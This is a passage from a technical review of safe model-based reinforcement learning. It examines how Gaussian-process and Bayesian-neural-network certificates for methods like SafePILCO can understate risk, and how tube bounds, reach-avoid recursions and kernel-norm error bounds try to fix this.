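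Two more recent methods check the system's behaviour while it runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses several neural networks as the dynamics model and takes its first data from a controller already known to be safe. It had far fewer violations than most of the methods it was compared with, and its final reward was slightly below the best of theirs. Adding a rough model written in advance cut the violations by about another factor of ten. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a standard model-free learner violated the constraints in 4.6% of training episodes. With a predictive safeguard that could abort an episode, it had no violations in ten runs, and its final reward was about 12% lower. These tasks differ from SafePILCO's, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.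 However, zero violations during training, which SafePILCO achieved only on linear systems, has now been reported for other methods on at least some tasks.

*Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019), also from the Oxford group, warns that moment matching can underestimate the uncertainty of predictions over several steps, so a controller that violates the constraints may pass the check. It proposes keeping the check but comparing the safe set with a proven bound on the model's trajectories instead of an estimate.

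## Proving bounds on the model's multi-step predictions

Because moment matching discards the shape of each predicted distribution, every later prediction starts from a distribution of the wrong shape. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, constructed a small system in which this goes badly wrong. The state is a single number, there is no control, and the next state is

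$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(x)\,x^4 & \text{if } |x| < 1,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

States with magnitude below 1 shrink quickly. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.41, then 0.03, then practically zero. States with magnitude 1 or more never move, so if the starting state is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.6, about 20% of trajectories stay where they start.

The table shows what moment matching predicts for this start, assuming that the model has learned $h$ perfectly.

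| Step | Predicted variance | Predicted share beyond 1 | True share beyond 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 13.4% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 6.2% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | 19.7% |

After one step, the true distribution has a spike near zero and two tails beyond 1. A Gaussian with the same variance puts less probability beyond 1 and more in between, where the next step pulls it towards zero. The true variance never falls below 0.39.

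Polymenakos and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on data from this system and raised the starting variance from 0.1 to 0.6. The prediction was good at 0.1, where hardly any trajectories started beyond 1. As the variance grew, more trajectories stayed outside the band of two predicted standard deviations. On another system, whose state stayed Gaussian at every step, the two-standard-deviation band contained nearly all of 100 sampled trajectories.

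An error like this can let an unsafe policy pass SafePILCO's check. If the safe set is $|x| \le 1.5$, the true risk is 5.3%, but multiplying the predicted step probabilities gives a risk of 3.0%, so the policy would pass with ε = 0.05. The error is much worse late in the episode. If the designer required the state to be near zero by step 5, the model would predict almost certain success, although a fifth of the trajectories fail.

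*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) approximates the mean prediction by its tangent at the predicted state, which takes less computation than moment matching. In the example, the tangent at zero is flat, so the predicted variance would collapse after a single step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) still uses moment matching for a safety decision. It computes regions meant to contain the trajectory while a backup policy (a trusted controller that can take over) is running. The stated probability for these regions holds only to the extent that the Gaussian approximation is accurate.

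Predicting one step at a time can also overstate the uncertainty. In a simulated steering task in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), such a method overestimated the uncertainty so much that no collision-free zone remained for the third predicted step, and the planner had no solution.

### A tube around the predicted path

Polymenakos and colleagues replace the approximate distribution with a region that provably contains most of the model's trajectories. The construction has four parts.

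First, the program fixes a predicted path $\hat{x}_0, \hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_T$. Any path is valid, and the means from moment matching are a convenient choice. The error $e_t$ is the distance between the actual state $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_t$, summed over the coordinates. At each step, the program picks a width $K_t$, and the states within $K_t$ of $\hat{x}_t$ form a region $I_t$. These regions form a tube around the path.

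Second, Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the probability of being outside the tube at one step in terms of the step before:

$$\Pr(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) \le \Pr\Bigl(\sup_{x \in I_t} |\hat{x}_{t+1} - f(x,u_t)| > K_{t+1}\Bigr)\Pr(e_t \le K_t) + \Pr(e_t > K_t).$$

A trajectory can be outside at step $t+1$ either because it was already outside at step $t$ or because the step carried it out. The last term covers the first case by counting every trajectory that was already outside as staying outside. The theorem bounds the probability of the second case using the point of $I_t$ from which the model's next state lands farthest from the path. The "sup" is this largest deviation.

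Third, the program bounds the probability of a large deviation. For a Gaussian process with $n$ state coordinates,

$$\Pr\bigl(\sup(\cdot) > K_{t+1}\bigr) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta_i^2}{2\xi_i}\right), \qquad \eta_i = \frac{K_{t+1} - m}{n} - \rho_i.$$

Here $m$ is the largest distance between the path and the mean prediction from any point in $I_t$, and $\xi_i$ is the largest predictive variance of coordinate $i$ in the region. The term $\rho_i$ accounts for the many values a random function can take within the region, and it grows with the size of the region and the roughness of the function. The margin $\eta_i$ is the width left after these deductions, and it must be positive.

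To compute $m$ and $\xi_i$, the program bounds the kernel between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the formulas for the mean and variance. It then tightens the result by splitting the region into smaller pieces, which is called *branch and bound*. A feedback policy adds little computation, because the program only needs the smallest and largest actions the policy can take in the region.

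Fourth, the program chooses the smallest $K_{t+1}$ that keeps the total below ε. Suppose ε is 0.10, the state has one coordinate, and at most 4% of trajectories are already outside. The probability of a large deviation can then be at most (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96, or 6.25%, which requires a margin of 2.6 standard deviations. If 9.9% were already outside, the required margin would be 3.9 standard deviations. A suitable width always exists, because the bound falls towards zero as $K_{t+1}$ grows.

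If every region of the tube lies inside the safe set, the policy passes.

### Each time step or the whole episode

The paper's final guarantee is that at each time step, considered separately, the state is in the tube with probability greater than 1 − ε. SafePILCO needs a guarantee for the whole episode. With ε = 0.10, the union bound only limits the probability of leaving the tube to 50% over five steps, and it gives no useful limit over ten. Dividing ε by the number of steps would give a guarantee for the whole episode, but it would widen the tube.

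The recursion supports a stronger conclusion than the one in the paper. Once a trajectory leaves the tube, it is counted as outside from then on, so the recursion's value at the last step includes every trajectory that ever left. If that value is below ε, the probability of staying in the tube for the whole episode is above 1 − ε.

The factor $\Pr(e_t \le K_t)$ in the theorem relies on the assumption that the model's errors at different steps are independent. Leaving the factor out makes the bound slightly larger but removes this assumption, so the tube can also cover an error that persists throughout an episode. Moment matching greatly understated the risk in the earlier example, where a system drifts by the same unknown amount at every step. A tube that allows a 1% risk per step would widen by at least 0.26 at each step and reach at least 2.6 after ten steps. This is far beyond the limit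 of 1, so the check would correctly reject the policy.

### Results on small systems

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. Polymenakos and colleagues trained a model on 500 random actions and computed 90% bounds for a fixed sequence of five actions. Of 1,000 trajectories simulated with the car's true dynamics, 91.6% stayed within the bounds.

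The tube widened quickly over the five actions, as the bound on the position grew from 0.020 to 0.225 and the bound on the velocity from 0.020 to 0.595. By the end, the velocity bound was larger than any speed on the predicted path, so even the car's direction was no longer guaranteed.

The bounds contain only 91.6% of trajectories, which is fewer than one would expect given how wide they are. The rule for choosing the widths may partly explain this, since the smallest acceptable $K_0$ alone leaves almost 10% of starting states outside the tube. Model error may also contribute, because the bounds came from the model but were compared with trajectories from the true system.

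The other tests used feedback controllers, which can stop the tube from widening. Polymenakos and colleagues trained each model on 300 observations, set ε to 0.10, and compared the bounds with 1,000 simulated trajectories of the true system, each with five transitions. All bounds started at 0.165.

| System | Final bound for each coordinate | Transitions outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 coordinate, linear, no control | 0.186 | 7.3% |
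| 1 coordinate, linear, stabilising controller | 0.163 | 9.0% |
| 2 coordinates, linear, one action | 0.145, 0.148 | 8.4% |
| 2 coordinates, linear, two actions | 0.154, 0.150 | 9.6% |
| 2 coordinates, quadratic, PILCO controller | 0.005, 0.134 | 3.5% |
| 3 coordinates, linear, two actions | 0.157, 0.147, 0.165 | 6.6% |

The bounds mostly narrowed with a controller, which suggests that the tube method could handle longer episodes when the policy corrects errors. The method didn't always detect that a system was settling down. For example, the third coordinate of the last system shrinks towards zero on its own, but its bound stayed the same.

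All the rates are below 10%, but they are measured per transition rather than per episode. If 9.6% of transitions fall outside the bounds and each episode has five transitions, the share of episodes with at least one such transition could be anywhere from 9.6% to 48%. These results therefore support the per-step guarantee but don't show how often the bounds held for whole episodes.

### Using the tube in SafePILCO

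Bounding the mean takes time proportional to the number of observations, $M$, and bounding the variance takes time proportional to $M^2$. Branch and bound takes the most computation, because in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. The program repeats the calculation for every coordinate and every time step. None of the tests had more than three coordinates, whereas SafePILCO's junction problem has four, the heating problem seven and the swimmer eight.

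Polymenakos therefore suggests using the tube only for the final check and keeping moment matching in the search. The search evaluates 50 to 100 policies before it proposes one, and the tube provides no gradient to guide it.

This division of work would also correct a weakness of the original check, which repeats the calculation that the search has just optimised. A policy that looks safe only because of the Gaussian approximation could pass the original check, but the approximation would not help it pass the new one. Policies that exploit errors in the learned model could still pass, since the search and the check use the same model.

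With a wider bound, more policies fail the safety check, including safe ones, and SafePILCO can already get stuck when no policy passes. Polymenakos and colleagues left a full test of the combination to future work.

### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) developed a different kind of certificate for neural-network models. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Different sets of weights that are plausible given the data produce different predictions, and the spread of these predictions represents the model's uncertainty.

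The certificate concerns a *reach-avoid* property, which requires the system to reach a goal region G within N steps and stay in the safe set S until it gets there. A policy that keeps the system parked would satisfy SafePILCO's constraint but not this property. The property doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the goal.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At the end, $V_N(x)$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps,

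$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x))\,dx',$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G$ and $\mathbf{1}_S$ equal 1 inside their regions and 0 outside, and $\pi_k(x)$ is the policy's action. Suppose a robot is two moves from the goal, each move succeeds with probability 0.95, and a failed move ends in a crash. The probability of success is then 0.95 from one move away and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 from two. Each step starts from a particular state, so the recursion gives the probability for the whole episode without SafePILCO's assumption that the steps are independent.

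The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound. They divide the state space into small cells, draw sets of weights from the model's distribution, and widen each set into a box. For each cell and each box of weights, they compute limits on where the next state can be. A box counts only if every possible next state lies in cells whose bound is high enough. Multiplying the total probability of these boxes by the bound already established for the next step gives a lower bound for the current cell.

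The same recursion can also construct a policy. The program tries many actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest lower bound, instead of following a given policy. The 2021 paper compares the bounds with 100 simulations of the learned model, before and after this kind of optimisation.

| Task | Simulated success | Certified | Simulated, optimised policy | Certified, optimised policy |
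|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 73.8% | 44.4% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Car, zigzag course | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 100% | 66.8% | 100% | 97.1% |

For the original policies, the certified probability was 21 to 33 percentage points below the simulated rate. Optimisation reduced the gap to about 3 points in two tasks. However, if the required success rate were 90%, the car would still fail the check despite succeeding in every simulation.

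*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extended the policy construction and tested it on three obstacle courses with a puck that has four state variables. The original policies had only a penalty for coming close to obstacles, whereas the new ones maximised the probability of avoiding them. The average certified probability over the state space rose from about 0.2 to between 0.60 and 0.79, and the success rate in simulation rose from about 80% to between 94% and 100%. On the hardest course, the share of states with any certificate rose from 19% to 91%.

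Optimising a proven lower bound is safer than optimising SafePILCO's estimate, because the true probability under the model is never below the bound, however high the search raises it. The search can still exploit differences between the model and the real system.

Certifying a policy for 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and constructing a policy took eight hours. Dividing each state variable into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells for four variables and 25.6 billion for eight, and the program must process every cell at every time step. Using larger cells makes the computation faster but the bounds looser, because each bound has to hold for every state in its cell.

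Other parts of the method also loosen the bound. The method counts only the central 99% of the noise in each coordinate, so with four coordinates the bound loses about 4% per step, or a third over ten steps. Deeper networks also lowered the average bound, from 0.81 with one layer to 0.76 with two and 0.62 with three. But drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer result to 0.87 and took only 1.5 times as long, so much of that loss came from too little computation.

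The 2021 paper reports certificates for a 25-dimensional car, counting 23 state variables and two actions. These certificates cover a single step and concern only whether the next action moves the car away from its goal. The 2023 paper's 48-dimensional result also covers one step, with a bound of about 0.5. The largest system with a certificate over several steps was a simulated ball robot with eight state variables, and even there the program did not divide up the variables it treated as irrelevant to safety.

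### Newer ways to tighten the bounds

A tube becomes too wide partly because it is computed from the worst case again at every step. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* describes a related method that encloses all possible next states in an ellipsoid, then repeats this from the enlarged region. Prajapat and colleagues point out that such methods ignore that the unknown function is the same at every step. The worst case at one step may require a different function from the worst case at the next, although the real system has only one.

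Their method of sampling whole functions avoids most of this. If one sampled function is within a distance $r$ of the real one everywhere, then after $k$ steps the real state is within

$$(r + \bar{w})\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

of that function's trajectory, up to a constant factor. Here $\bar{w}$ is a limit on the noise, and $L$ limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two states. The guarantee covers all steps together. Only the remaining error $r$ and the noise accumulate from step to step, but they can still grow quickly. For $L = 0.9$ the sum is 6.5 after ten steps, while for $L = 1.2$ it is 26 after ten steps and 187 after twenty. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated the method only on simulations of a car and a pendulum.

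*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) instead improves the shape of the predicted distribution. The method replaces the current distribution with a finite set of weighted points, moves each point through the dynamics and places the noise distribution around the result. This gives a mixture of Gaussians, which can keep groups of states separate. In the $x^4$ example, a mixture could represent both the trajectories near zero and those that stay beyond 1.

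They also bound the mixture's error by its *Wasserstein distance* from the true distribution. Roughly, this is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the version of this distance based on squared lengths is at most $\theta$, one can pair the true states with the mixture's states so that a pair is more than $d$ apart with probability at most $(\theta/d)^2$. For $\theta = 0.02$ and $d = 0.1$, this is 4%. The true probability of a violation at that step is then at most 4% plus the mixture's probability of being within 0.1 of the unsafe set.

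If a system brings any two states closer together at every step, the error bound settles at a fixed value, so predictions can extend indefinitely. Adams and colleagues tested the method on several systems, including some described by neural networks. But they treat the dynamics function as known, with uncertainty only in the noise and the starting state. Bounding the error for a learned function with uncertain weights would need an additional argument.

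### What the certificates prove

The certificates for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks guarantee that, if the system's transitions follow the learned model's probability distribution, a given policy will keep the state in a given region, or reach the goal safely, with at least the calculated probability. The proofs do not show that the model matches the real system. Polymenakos and colleagues explicitly assume that the real function is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process, and they leave the model's error to future work.

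Wicker and colleagues draw new network weights at every step, so an error that would persist in reality partly averages out in the model. Even an exact certificate for such a model could therefore understate the drifting system's risk about as badly as moment matching does.

The certificate also depends on how the program fits the model, and an overconfident model can produce a higher bound than a less confident one. On one obstacle course, Wicker and colleagues fitted the network with two standard approximations, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference, which is known to understate uncertainty, gave 5 to 10 times less uncertainty about the dynamics than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The policies learned with variational inference had an average certified probability of 0.40, compared with 0.21 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although their simulated success rates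 were similar, at 83% and 79%. The policies differed slightly, but Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to the lower uncertainty.

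## From the model to the real system: what the certificate assumes

A short argument turns a certificate for the model into a claim about the machine:

1. If the system behaves as the learned model predicts, its trajectory under this policy stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. The model's uncertainty covers the real system.
3. Therefore the real system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε.

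Bounds on the model's own trajectories can prove the first premise. The second is too vague to prove anything. A precise version would require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real dynamics function lies within a known distance of the model's mean everywhere. It would also require that the policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε for every function within that distance. The probability of a violation is then at most ε + δ, or 11% for ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.01.

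The tolerance ε applies to each episode, while δ limits the chance that an unlucky data set produces a false error bound. That error affects every episode that relies on the bound, so with δ = 0.01, one learning run in a hundred could produce a policy that fails almost every time.

Polymenakos's thesis does not estimate or bound the model error, so SafePILCO has no δ. It relies instead on the variance of the Gaussian process. The main reason is that bounding the error requires assumptions about the real system, and the method was meant to work with very little prior knowledge. For the same reason, SafePILCO learns its models from scratch even where an engineer could supply approximate equations. Polymenakos regards error bounds as complementary to this approach and thinks combining the two is promising.

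This division of labour is reasonable, but relying on the variance also means assuming that the real system is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process. The designer makes that assumption by choosing a kernel.

### Bounding the model error

The main alternative treats the real dynamics as one fixed, unknown function and limits how rough it can be. Each kernel has an associated space of functions, called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points $z_i$:

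$$f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i c_i\, k(\tilde{x}, z_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(z_i, z_j).$$

The *norm* $\|f\|$ grows with the size of the function and with how sharply it changes. For the squared exponential kernel with $\alpha = 1$, any function that falls from 1 to −1 within one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and any function that falls that far within a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20.

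Suppose someone knows a number $B$ that the norm of the real function does not exceed. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|f(\tilde{x}) - m(\tilde{x})| \le \beta \sqrt{v(\tilde{x})} \quad \text{for every input } \tilde{x},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the Gaussian process. One common formula for the factor is

$$\beta = B + 4\sigma_w\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

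The *information capacity* $\gamma_n$ is the most that $n$ observations could reveal about the function, and $\sigma_w$ limits the size of the measurement noise. With $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $\gamma_n = 10$ and δ = 0.01, raising $B$ from 2 to 20 increases β from about 3.6 to about 21.6.

The probability here comes only from the noise in the data. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that the bound would hold even if an adversary chose the function, as long as the function's norm stayed within its limit. This guarantee is stronger than one that averages over random functions, but it does not follow from assuming that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with this kernel, because such a draw almost never has a finite norm.

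The factor can change whether a policy passes the safety check. If the predicted state is two standard deviations inside a limit, SafePILCO computes a risk of 2.3% for that step. With β = 3.6, the interval extends well past the limit, so a check based on the error bound would reject the policy.

### A planner that uses the bound

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built a complete method on this bound. An engineer supplies approximate equations $h$, and the Gaussian process learns the remaining error $g$:

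$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t), \qquad \|g\| \le B.$$

The program then predicts regions instead of distributions. For a fixed action, one step works as follows.

1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains the current state.
2. Replace $h$ with its tangent at the centre of the ellipsoid and $g$ with the model's mean there. This moves and stretches the ellipsoid.
3. For each coordinate, compute a margin for everything that step 2 left out:

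$$\beta\sqrt{v} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_h r^2 + L_g r.$$

4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid and repeat.

Here $r$ is the largest distance from the centre to a point of the ellipsoid, $L_h$ is an upper bound on how fast the slope of $h$ changes, and $L_g$ is an upper bound on the slope of $g$. With β = 3.6, $\sqrt{v} = 0.01$, $r = 0.1$, $L_h = 1$ and $L_g = 0.5$, the margin is 0.036 + 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.091. More than half of it comes from treating $g$ as constant across the ellipsoid. Koller and colleagues note that using a tangent for the learned part as well would make the prediction less conservative.

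Because the error bound holds for every input at once, the probability that the real trajectory stays inside all the ellipsoids is at least 1 − δ. The proof does not need to divide δ among the time steps or assume that errors at different steps are independent. The bound also covers errors that push in the same direction throughout an episode, whose effect moment matching can badly underestimate. However, the system equation contains no random disturbance, so a system with its own noise would need an extra margin at each step.

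The planner accepts only plans whose ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and end in a region that a backup policy can keep the system inside. Koller and colleagues prove that the system then satisfies its constraints at all future times with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum, with approximate equations that gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction. The theorem does not cover this experiment, which set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. Even with β at 2, the program explored best with plans of four steps. At five steps, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was already large enough to make the program too cautious. A larger β would probably have shortened the useful plans further.

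### Nobody knows the norm

Polymenakos objects that the constants in this method are very difficult to compute in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) solve this problem for the information capacity by using a newer formula that replaces it with a quantity computed directly from the data. The norm is much harder to determine. They review the known mathematical descriptions of it and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An engineer may know a car's mass or its maximum braking force, but neither gives a value for $B$.

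Their experiments concern *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which tunes a few settings, such as a controller's gains, by testing different values. It tests only values whose performance, according to a Gaussian process, will stay above a safety threshold. They generated a test function with a norm of 10 and ran a standard algorithm, SafeOpt, on it 10,000 times for each way of choosing β.

| How the program chose β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
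|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. The kernel was correct in all three cases, so β alone caused these failures. A valid β is never smaller than $B$, so for this function it is at least 10, five times the convenient constant.

Constants of 2, 3 and 4 are nevertheless common. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat for control engineers that such constants remove all the theoretical guarantees. They acknowledge that the constants have worked on real robots, which is the best argument for using them. An engineer who can tolerate a few failures can also adjust the constant until failures become rare, but the purpose of the certificate is to avoid failures from the first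 trial.

Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem either. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting $B$ too high makes the program overly conservative, while setting it too low may allow unsafe trials. In the extreme case, no new trial looks safe and learning stops. SafePILCO reaches the same deadlock when no policy passes its check.

### Replacing or estimating the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a limit $L$ on the function's slope. If a trial gave the value $y$ and the noise never exceeds $E$, another setting at distance $d$ is certainly safe when

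$$y - E - L\,d \ge \text{threshold}.$$

For example, with a measured value of 1, noise of at most 0.1, a slope of at most 2 and a threshold of 0, every setting within 0.45 of the trial is safe. This conclusion does not depend on the Gaussian process, so a bad model can only slow the search. Engineers can sometimes derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, so it is much easier to defend than a norm. But it is still an assumption, and estimating it from trials would require trials already known to be safe. The method also covers only a single function of the controller's settings. Applying a slope limit to the dynamics would require carrying the error through every time step, and that error can grow quickly.

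Others try to estimate the norm from data. The obvious estimate is the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the observations, but it never exceeds the true norm, so any error is on the unsafe side. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) suggests multiplying this estimate by a safety factor, but describes finding a reliable bound that isn't too conservative as an open problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data.

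Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the estimate a firmer basis. They evaluate the function on finer and finer grids and record how the norm of the interpolating function grows. For certain kernels, the rate at which this growth must level off is known from theory, so they can fit a curve and extrapolate to the limit. In the 16 test cases where they knew the true norm, all with a single input, their upper estimate was at least as large as the true norm in 15 and fell short by less than 0.002% in the other.

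These results are very accurate, but the method's conditions are hard to meet for a machine with unknown dynamics. It needs noise-free values and safe access to the whole grid, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel that SafePILCO uses. The grids for two inputs had up to 81 points per side. The junction problem has four state variables and one action, so a grid of that density would have about 3.5 billion points, many of them collisions. In the method's own control example, the unknown function was an existing controller for a chemical reactor. A computer can evaluate that controller as often as needed without using the reactor.

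Other recent work improves different parts of the bound. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound for functions with several outputs, which suits dynamics models. Tighter bounds have practical value because, in a simulated control task in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the choice of bound affected how often the safe controller succeeded. But better handling of the noise does not provide an upper limit on the norm of the unknown model error. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which extends the bounds to a faster approximation of Gaussian processes, still requires this limit.

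### Kernel settings fitted to the same data

Both approaches also depend on the kernel's settings, especially its length-scales. SafePILCO normally chooses them by evidence maximisation, from the same observations it then uses for prediction. With few observations, short and long length-scales may fit the data almost equally well, but the program keeps only the best-fitting value and treats it as known.

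If the fitted length-scale is too long, the variance grows too slowly away from the data. In the one-observation example from the background section, the variance at a distance of 1 is 0.64 when the length-scale is 1. A fitted length-scale of 3 would reduce it to 0.11 and cut the predicted standard deviation by more than half. The norm also depends on the length-scale. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the space of a kernel with one length-scale and lie outside the space of the same kernel with another. The function then has no finite norm for the second kernel, so no value of $B$ is valid.

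Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, replace the single best value with a range. They start from a probability distribution over the settings, update it with the data, and find lower and upper limits that contain the true settings with high probability. They then use the variance for the shortest length-scales in that range, the most cautious choice, and enlarge β to cover the rest of the range.

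They compared this with an ordinary Gaussian process on several data sets by counting how often a test value fell outside each method's interval. On data from a robot arm, with 21 inputs, 97–98% of test values fell outside the ordinary interval and 1–8% fell outside theirs. In a simulated control task with only ten observations, their method kept a one-jointed arm within the desired error, while the ordinary Gaussian process did not.

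The alarming robot-arm result probably overstates the problem. The intervals extended only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, standard deviations on each side, so even a perfect Gaussian prediction would fail at 16% of points. The test values also contained measurement noise, which the interval for the underlying function does not include. With thousands of observations, that interval can become narrower than the noise. The remedy was unreliable on a data set of house prices, where its interval failed at 19% of test points with 50 observations and 35% with 450.

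Capone and colleagues also replaced the factor from their theorem with a constant, because the theoretical value was impractically large. The experiments are therefore evidence that the wider range of settings helps in practice, but they do not test the guarantee.

Their method assumes that the real function is a random draw from a Gaussian process. They argue that this assumption gives them a principled way to handle unknown settings, an advantage with no direct equivalent in the bounded-norm approach. Wenzel and colleagues reply that a random function often misdescribes a control problem, which has one fixed system. Both points are fair, because a random-draw certificate can be correct on average over many imagined systems and still be badly wrong for the one in the laboratory, while a bounded-norm certificate applies to that system but requires a bound on the function's norm that nobody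 can supply.

### Choosing the policy that looks safest

SafePILCO uses the same estimate of $Q$ to search for a policy and to check it, so the search can turn the model's errors into a bias, even if those errors are small and equally likely in either direction.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 10% and every candidate policy has a true risk of 15%, so none should pass. The model's estimate of each risk has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The program submits the candidate with the lowest estimate to the check.

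| Number of candidates | Average lowest estimate | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 39% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | almost 100% |

Each estimate is correct on average, but with 100 candidates the program almost always approves a policy that is too risky. Searching more candidates lowers the approved policy's estimated risk without lowering its actual risk.

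The effect in SafePILCO is probably smaller. Many of the policies that a search evaluates are similar and have similar errors, so they count as far fewer independent candidates. The candidates also differ in their true risk, so some of the improvement the search finds is real. However, after every rejection the program searches again with the same model, which increases the chance that a policy passes because of the model's errors.

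Selection would cause no bias if the random-draw assumption were exactly true and the program computed $Q$ without approximation. The probability would then already account for all the data and be correct for whichever policy the search chose. The bias comes from errors that the model's uncertainty does not represent, such as a wrong length-scale or the Gaussian approximation.

A valid bounded-norm interval still holds after the search selects a policy, because it holds for all inputs at once and therefore for every policy the search could propose. This is one of the best arguments for β, but it fails if a convenient constant replaces the valid value. Without such a bound, the program needs evidence the search did not use, such as fresh test runs of the chosen policy.

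### Contacts and sudden changes

The kernel's smoothness assumption fails when a robot's foot hits the floor, a gripper closes on an object or a valve switches. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over a gap of $d$ length-scales has a norm of at least about $2/d$ when $d$ is small. This lower bound goes to infinity as $d$ shrinks to zero, so a function with a true jump has no finite norm and no β is large enough. Assuming a limit on the function's slope fails for the same reason.

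Suppose the model has two observations half a length-scale apart, one on each side of such a jump, with values 1 and −1. With a noise variance of 0.01, the predicted mean halfway between them is 0 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.085. The real value there is close to 1 or −1, so the error is almost 12 predicted standard deviations. Refitting the kernel may help by shortening the length-scale, but SafePILCO uses the same length-scale everywhere, so this also raises the predicted standard deviation in smooth regions. If all the observations lie on one side of the jump, the data contain no evidence of it.

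Sharp changes would be less improbable under a kernel that allows rougher functions. But SafePILCO's moment-matching formulas rely on the squared exponential kernel, and Polymenakos notes that replacing it would require rethinking how the program predicts several steps ahead. Numerical integration is one possible substitute for the formulas.

Modelling contact accurately matters less when contact is itself the violation. At the junction, the model only has to be right until the cars touch, because the episode counts as unsafe from then on. For a walking robot, the model also has to be right during contact, because the robot touches the floor at every step.

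### Systems that change after deployment

All of these bounds assume that the function that generated the data also describes how the system will behave after deployment. That function can change when a machine wears, carries a different load or operates in different weather. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop. If wear reduces its braking rate from 8 to 7 metres per second every second, it needs 28.6 metres, and a policy that used to stop it 2 metres short of a wall would now hit the wall.

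The Gaussian process gives an observation from last year as much weight as one from this morning, so its uncertainty does not grow as the data age. In the earlier example with 100 observations at the same input, the standard deviation was about 0.01. If wear later changes the system's response by 0.05, the error is five standard deviations, but the model's standard deviation stays the same. A correct value of $B$ does not help, because the worn machine's response may be a different function that is just as smooth as the original.

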